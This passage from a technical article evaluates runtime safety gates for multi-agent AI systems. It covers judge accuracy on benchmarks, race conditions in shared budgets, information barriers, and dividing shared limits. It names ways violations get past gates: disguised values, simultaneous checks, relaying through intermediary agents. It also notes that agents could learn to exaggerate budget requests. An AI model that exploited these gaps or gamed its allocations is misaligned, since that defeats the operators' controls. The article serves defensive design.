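- T3 uses a small language model to assess what the action means.
- T4 uses a larger model for cases that T3 can't settle or that T1 marked for review.

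Chen and colleagues first tested the system on 300 cases they had constructed. It decided 94.00% correctly, blocking 95.35% of the violations and 7.81% of the harmless actions. The first two stages alone got 280 cases right. Their 20 errors were ten violations in which the sensitive value was disguised and ten harmless values, such as order numbers, that resembled sensitive ones. These stages got every disguised or lookalike case wrong and no others, so the score mostly reflects how many of these cases the researchers included.

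Access to the shared history accounted for most of the improvement over simpler gates. AgentSpec, the rule language with prepared responses, blocked none of the violations when it received only the current action. When it also received the earlier actions in the session, its accuracy was 93.00%, three cases behind OpenAgentFlow. But Llama Guard's accuracy fell from 87.33% to 73.33% when it also received the history as plain text, so more information doesn't necessarily help a judge.

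The second test used 1,220 cases from a public benchmark based on AgentDojo. Chen and colleagues also gave every case directly to Qwen3.8-27B, the judge model in T4.

| Result | OpenAgentFlow | Qwen3.8-27B alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 97.62% | 91.48% |
| Unsafe actions caught, of 352 | 340 (96.59%) | 347 (98.58%) |
| Safe actions wrongly stopped, of 868 | 17 (1.96%) | 99 (11.41%) |

The staged design prevented 82 false interventions, but missed violations rose from 5 to 12. A company that cares mainly about preventing leaks might therefore prefer the alternative, even though it is less accurate overall.

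These figures don't show how well the gate handles a mixed group of agents, because each case ran in its own session and no history passed between cases. The results also depend heavily on the language model used as the judge. A language model made the final decision in every case, in T3 for 718 cases and in T4 for 502. When Chen and colleagues changed the T4 model, the share of safe actions wrongly stopped among those 502 cases rose from 10.9% with Qwen to 45.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 60.3% with GPT-4o.

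A smaller test on an emulated Android phone came closer to real use by combining actions on the screen, API calls and actions planned by a language model. In 98 recorded runs, OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.5% of attacks and 3.45% of harmless actions. Chen and colleagues limit their guarantee to actions that pass through the gate, and disguised values can still evade its checks.

### Two payments checked at the same moment

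The argument for soundness assumes that the gate finishes with one proposal before it considers the next. Agents that run in parallel can break this assumption. Suppose the electrician has already received 300 dollars today and two agents each propose paying another 150:

| Step | Agent A's payment | Agent B's payment | Recorded total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The gate reads the total | | 300 |
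| 2 | | The gate reads the total | 300 |
| 3 | 300 + 150 = 450, so the gate allows it | | 300 |
| 4 | | 300 + 150 = 450, so the gate allows it | 300 |
| 5 | The payment goes through | The payment goes through | 600 |

Both checks applied the rule correctly to the number they read, but that number was out of date by step 4, a problem programmers call a race condition.

*Token Budgets* (2026) reproduces the problem with three sub-agents that share a budget of 60 units for calls to a language model. All three passed the check before any had recorded its usage. Each call used 23 units, so together they used 69.

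The remedy is to check the balance and reserve the amount in a single step. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for payments by agents, processes no other request between the two operations. In the example, agent A's check would immediately raise the recorded total to 450. Agent B's payment would then bring the total to 600, so the gate would block it. Payments that a person has approved need a reservation too, because another agent may have spent the money while the person was deciding.

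If the gate doesn't know in advance exactly how much of the budget an action will use, it has to reserve the most the action could use and release the rest afterwards. In *Token Budgets*, each call reserved 31 units. Two reservations would exceed the budget of 60, so only one call could run at a time, even though two calls would have used only 46 units. Reservations keep the rule sound, but they can delay actions that would have complied.

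The gate also needs a rule for actions with unclear outcomes, such as when a payment service stops responding after receiving a request. *Agent libOS* (2026) releases a reservation only when it is certain that the action never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement is available, it counts the full reserved amount as used. A gate for P2 should do the same, because releasing the money would let an agent pay again even if the first payment had gone through.

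### An information barrier between two agents

Some shared rules depend on what agents have read. Banks, for example, have to keep advisers who know about unannounced deals apart from traders who could profit from them. In an example from Kaptein and colleagues, an advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent and receives an answer. Each agent may have stayed within its own permissions, but information has crossed the barrier between advisers and traders.

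A gate that checks each agent separately can't detect this, so the barrier rule relies on Kaptein and colleagues' shared record of which agents have read which data.

In the product Kaptein and colleagues describe, this record is eventually consistent, so an update can take time to reach every copy. They acknowledge that the product may miss violations when many agents act at once. Suppose the advisory agent reads the deal file at noon and contacts the trading agent one second later, but the gate's copy of the record takes two seconds to update. The gate would allow the contact. It could prevent this by updating every copy before releasing the file, but each read would then take longer. They suggest accepting such delays only for the most sensitive barriers.

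The record also has to follow information through intermediaries. If the advisory agent asks a research agent to summarise the deal, and the research agent then talks to the trading agent, the gate needs a record that the research agent now has restricted information. Kaptein and colleagues say that, at a minimum, barrier markings and sensitivity levels should pass from an agent that does delegated work back to the agent that requested it. What else should pass back is an open problem. FORGE can track dependencies across agents, which Palumbo and colleagues believe no earlier runtime verification framework did.

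Permissions raise a similar problem. A sales agent without access to payroll data could ask the accounting agent for it. If the gate checks only whether the accounting agent may read the data, the request succeeds. To prevent this, the gate also has to check whether the agent receiving the answer is allowed to have it.

A complete record is hardest to maintain when the agents have different operators. If two companies are unwilling to show each other their agents' actions, neither company's gate can enforce a rule about the combined history. Kaptein and colleagues limit their framework to a single organisation and leave trust, liability and information sharing between organisations to later work.

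### Dividing a shared limit

Even with a perfect record, a gate may receive requests that are acceptable separately but not together. Suppose two agents share a daily budget of $800 for computing time, and one requests $700 while the other requests $200. Either request fits the budget alone, but together they total $900.

If the gate treats the requests as a single joint action (700, 200), it can project that action onto the set where *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 800. The projection formula for one linear rule gives λ = (900 − 800)/2 = 50, so each agent loses 50 dollars. The gate could instead reduce both requests by the same percentage or serve whichever arrives first:

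| Method | Agent that requested 700 | Agent that requested 200 | Reductions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Projection | 650 | 150 | 7% and 25% |
| Proportional scaling | 622 | 178 | 11% and 11% |
| First come, first served, with the larger request first | 700 | At most 100 | 0% and at least 50% |
| First come, first served, with the smaller request first | At most 600 | 200 | At least 14% and 0% |

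All four outcomes satisfy the rule. Projection takes the same amount from each agent, which is a much larger share of the smaller request. First come, first served favours faster agents, so a change of model or network connection could change who gets the money.

Proportional scaling is also a projection under a different measure of distance. Suppose the gate minimises

*w*₁(*u*₁ − 700)² + *w*₂(*u*₂ − 200)²

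within the same limit. Each agent's reduction is then inversely proportional to its weight. Equal weights give (650, 150), while weights of 1/700 and 1/200 give (622, 178). Whoever chooses the distance measure therefore also decides how to divide the loss.

Researchers in robotics treat such weights as a measure of responsibility. In *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024), two machines must change course to stay safe, and the weights determine how much each one changes. At one extreme, one machine makes the whole correction. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) extends this to larger groups and addresses how to determine the weights in a given situation.

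Dividing responsibility equally can also prevent the agents from completing their task. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) presents a method for training cooperating agents and illustrates this problem with a group carrying a load towards an obstacle. When the method gives every agent equal responsibility, their corrections conflict and the group gets stuck. If it instead assigns responsibility according to how much each agent's actions affect the violation, the agents move around the obstacle together.

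Agents with different aims may also exaggerate their requests. If the first agent requests 1,400 dollars instead of 700, proportional scaling gives it 700 and leaves 100 for the other. Projection gives it all 800, assuming no agent can receive a negative amount. An agent could learn to exaggerate by trial and error, without intending to deceive, if it finds that larger requests produce larger budgets.

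*Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (2026) uses an auction instead. Agents bid to avoid part of the correction, and the size of each agent's correction depends on how much it values its original plan. The demonstration used a small group of robots. If the agents belonged to different companies, an auction might favour the operator with the most money, so somebody would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

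Some requests can't be divided. A half-paid invoice may be useless, in which case one agent has to wait. Kaptein and colleagues' framework doesn't specify which task to stop when a shared risk budget runs out, and they say any order of priority is a policy choice for the organisation.

### Error rates and the mix of agents

When a rule needs a judge, the argument that the guarantee holds for every stream of proposals no longer applies. The judge's miss rate is an average over the violations it was tested on, and another agent's violations can be easier or harder to detect.

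Suppose a judge misses 2% of the violations proposed by type A agents and 20% of those proposed by type B agents. These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented. If type A proposes 90% of the violations, the overall miss rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

If the company adds type B agents until each type proposes half the violations, the overall rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%.

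The judge, its threshold and its accuracy on each type haven't changed. But a company that tested the gate with the original mix would think it misses fewer than 4% of violations.

The weights in this calculation are shares of the violations, which can differ greatly from shares of the agents or their actions. Suppose type B proposes only 10% of all actions, but 9% of its actions are violations, compared with 1% for type A. Out of 1,000 actions across the fleet, each type then proposes 9 violations. The fleet therefore has the 11% miss rate, even though type A proposes 90% of the actions.

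Conformal calibration has the same weakness because it requires future violations to resemble the ones used to set the threshold. If a company calibrates a separate threshold for each type of agent, Ray's guarantee holds within each type even when the mix changes. But the company then needs enough known violations from every type. A 5% target on single actions takes at least 19 violations per type, or 380 for twenty types. The same target over ten-step tasks takes at least 3,980 for twenty types.

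Separate thresholds don't help with an agent the company has never tested. Replacing an agent's model may effectively create a new type of agent, even if its name, tools and permissions stay the same. Until the company has new examples, it could block any of that agent's actions that require a judge. Exact rules such as P2 need no new calibration.

### Which guarantees carry over

| Guarantee | Does it hold for a different set of agents? |
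| --- | --- |
| No committed action breaks an exact rule | Yes, if every action passes the gate, the records contain what the rule needs, and the history is complete and current |
| The gate leaves compliant proposals unchanged | Yes for the agents' combined sequence, but not for each agent separately |
| The judge misses at most a stated share of violations | Only if the new violations resemble those used for calibration |
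| The agents can still complete their tasks | No |
| Each agent gets a fair share of a limited resource | No, unless the rules define a fair share and the gate can test it exactly |
| The agents' combined actions have a good result | Only as far as exact rules cover that result |

The fourth row depends on how each agent responds to refusals, and those responses differed even among the Qwen models that Sankar and colleagues tested. A company therefore has to measure task success again when it changes a model, even if the rules and the gate stay the same.

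A group of agents can also obey every rule and still get a poor result. Suppose two agents share a budget of 800 dollars, and each has to make two payments of 300 dollars to complete a purchase. Both make their first payment, which leaves 200 dollars, so neither can make its second. The company has spent 600 dollars and completed neither purchase. If the gate had reserved the full 600 dollars for one purchase before allowing its first payment, that purchase would have gone through.
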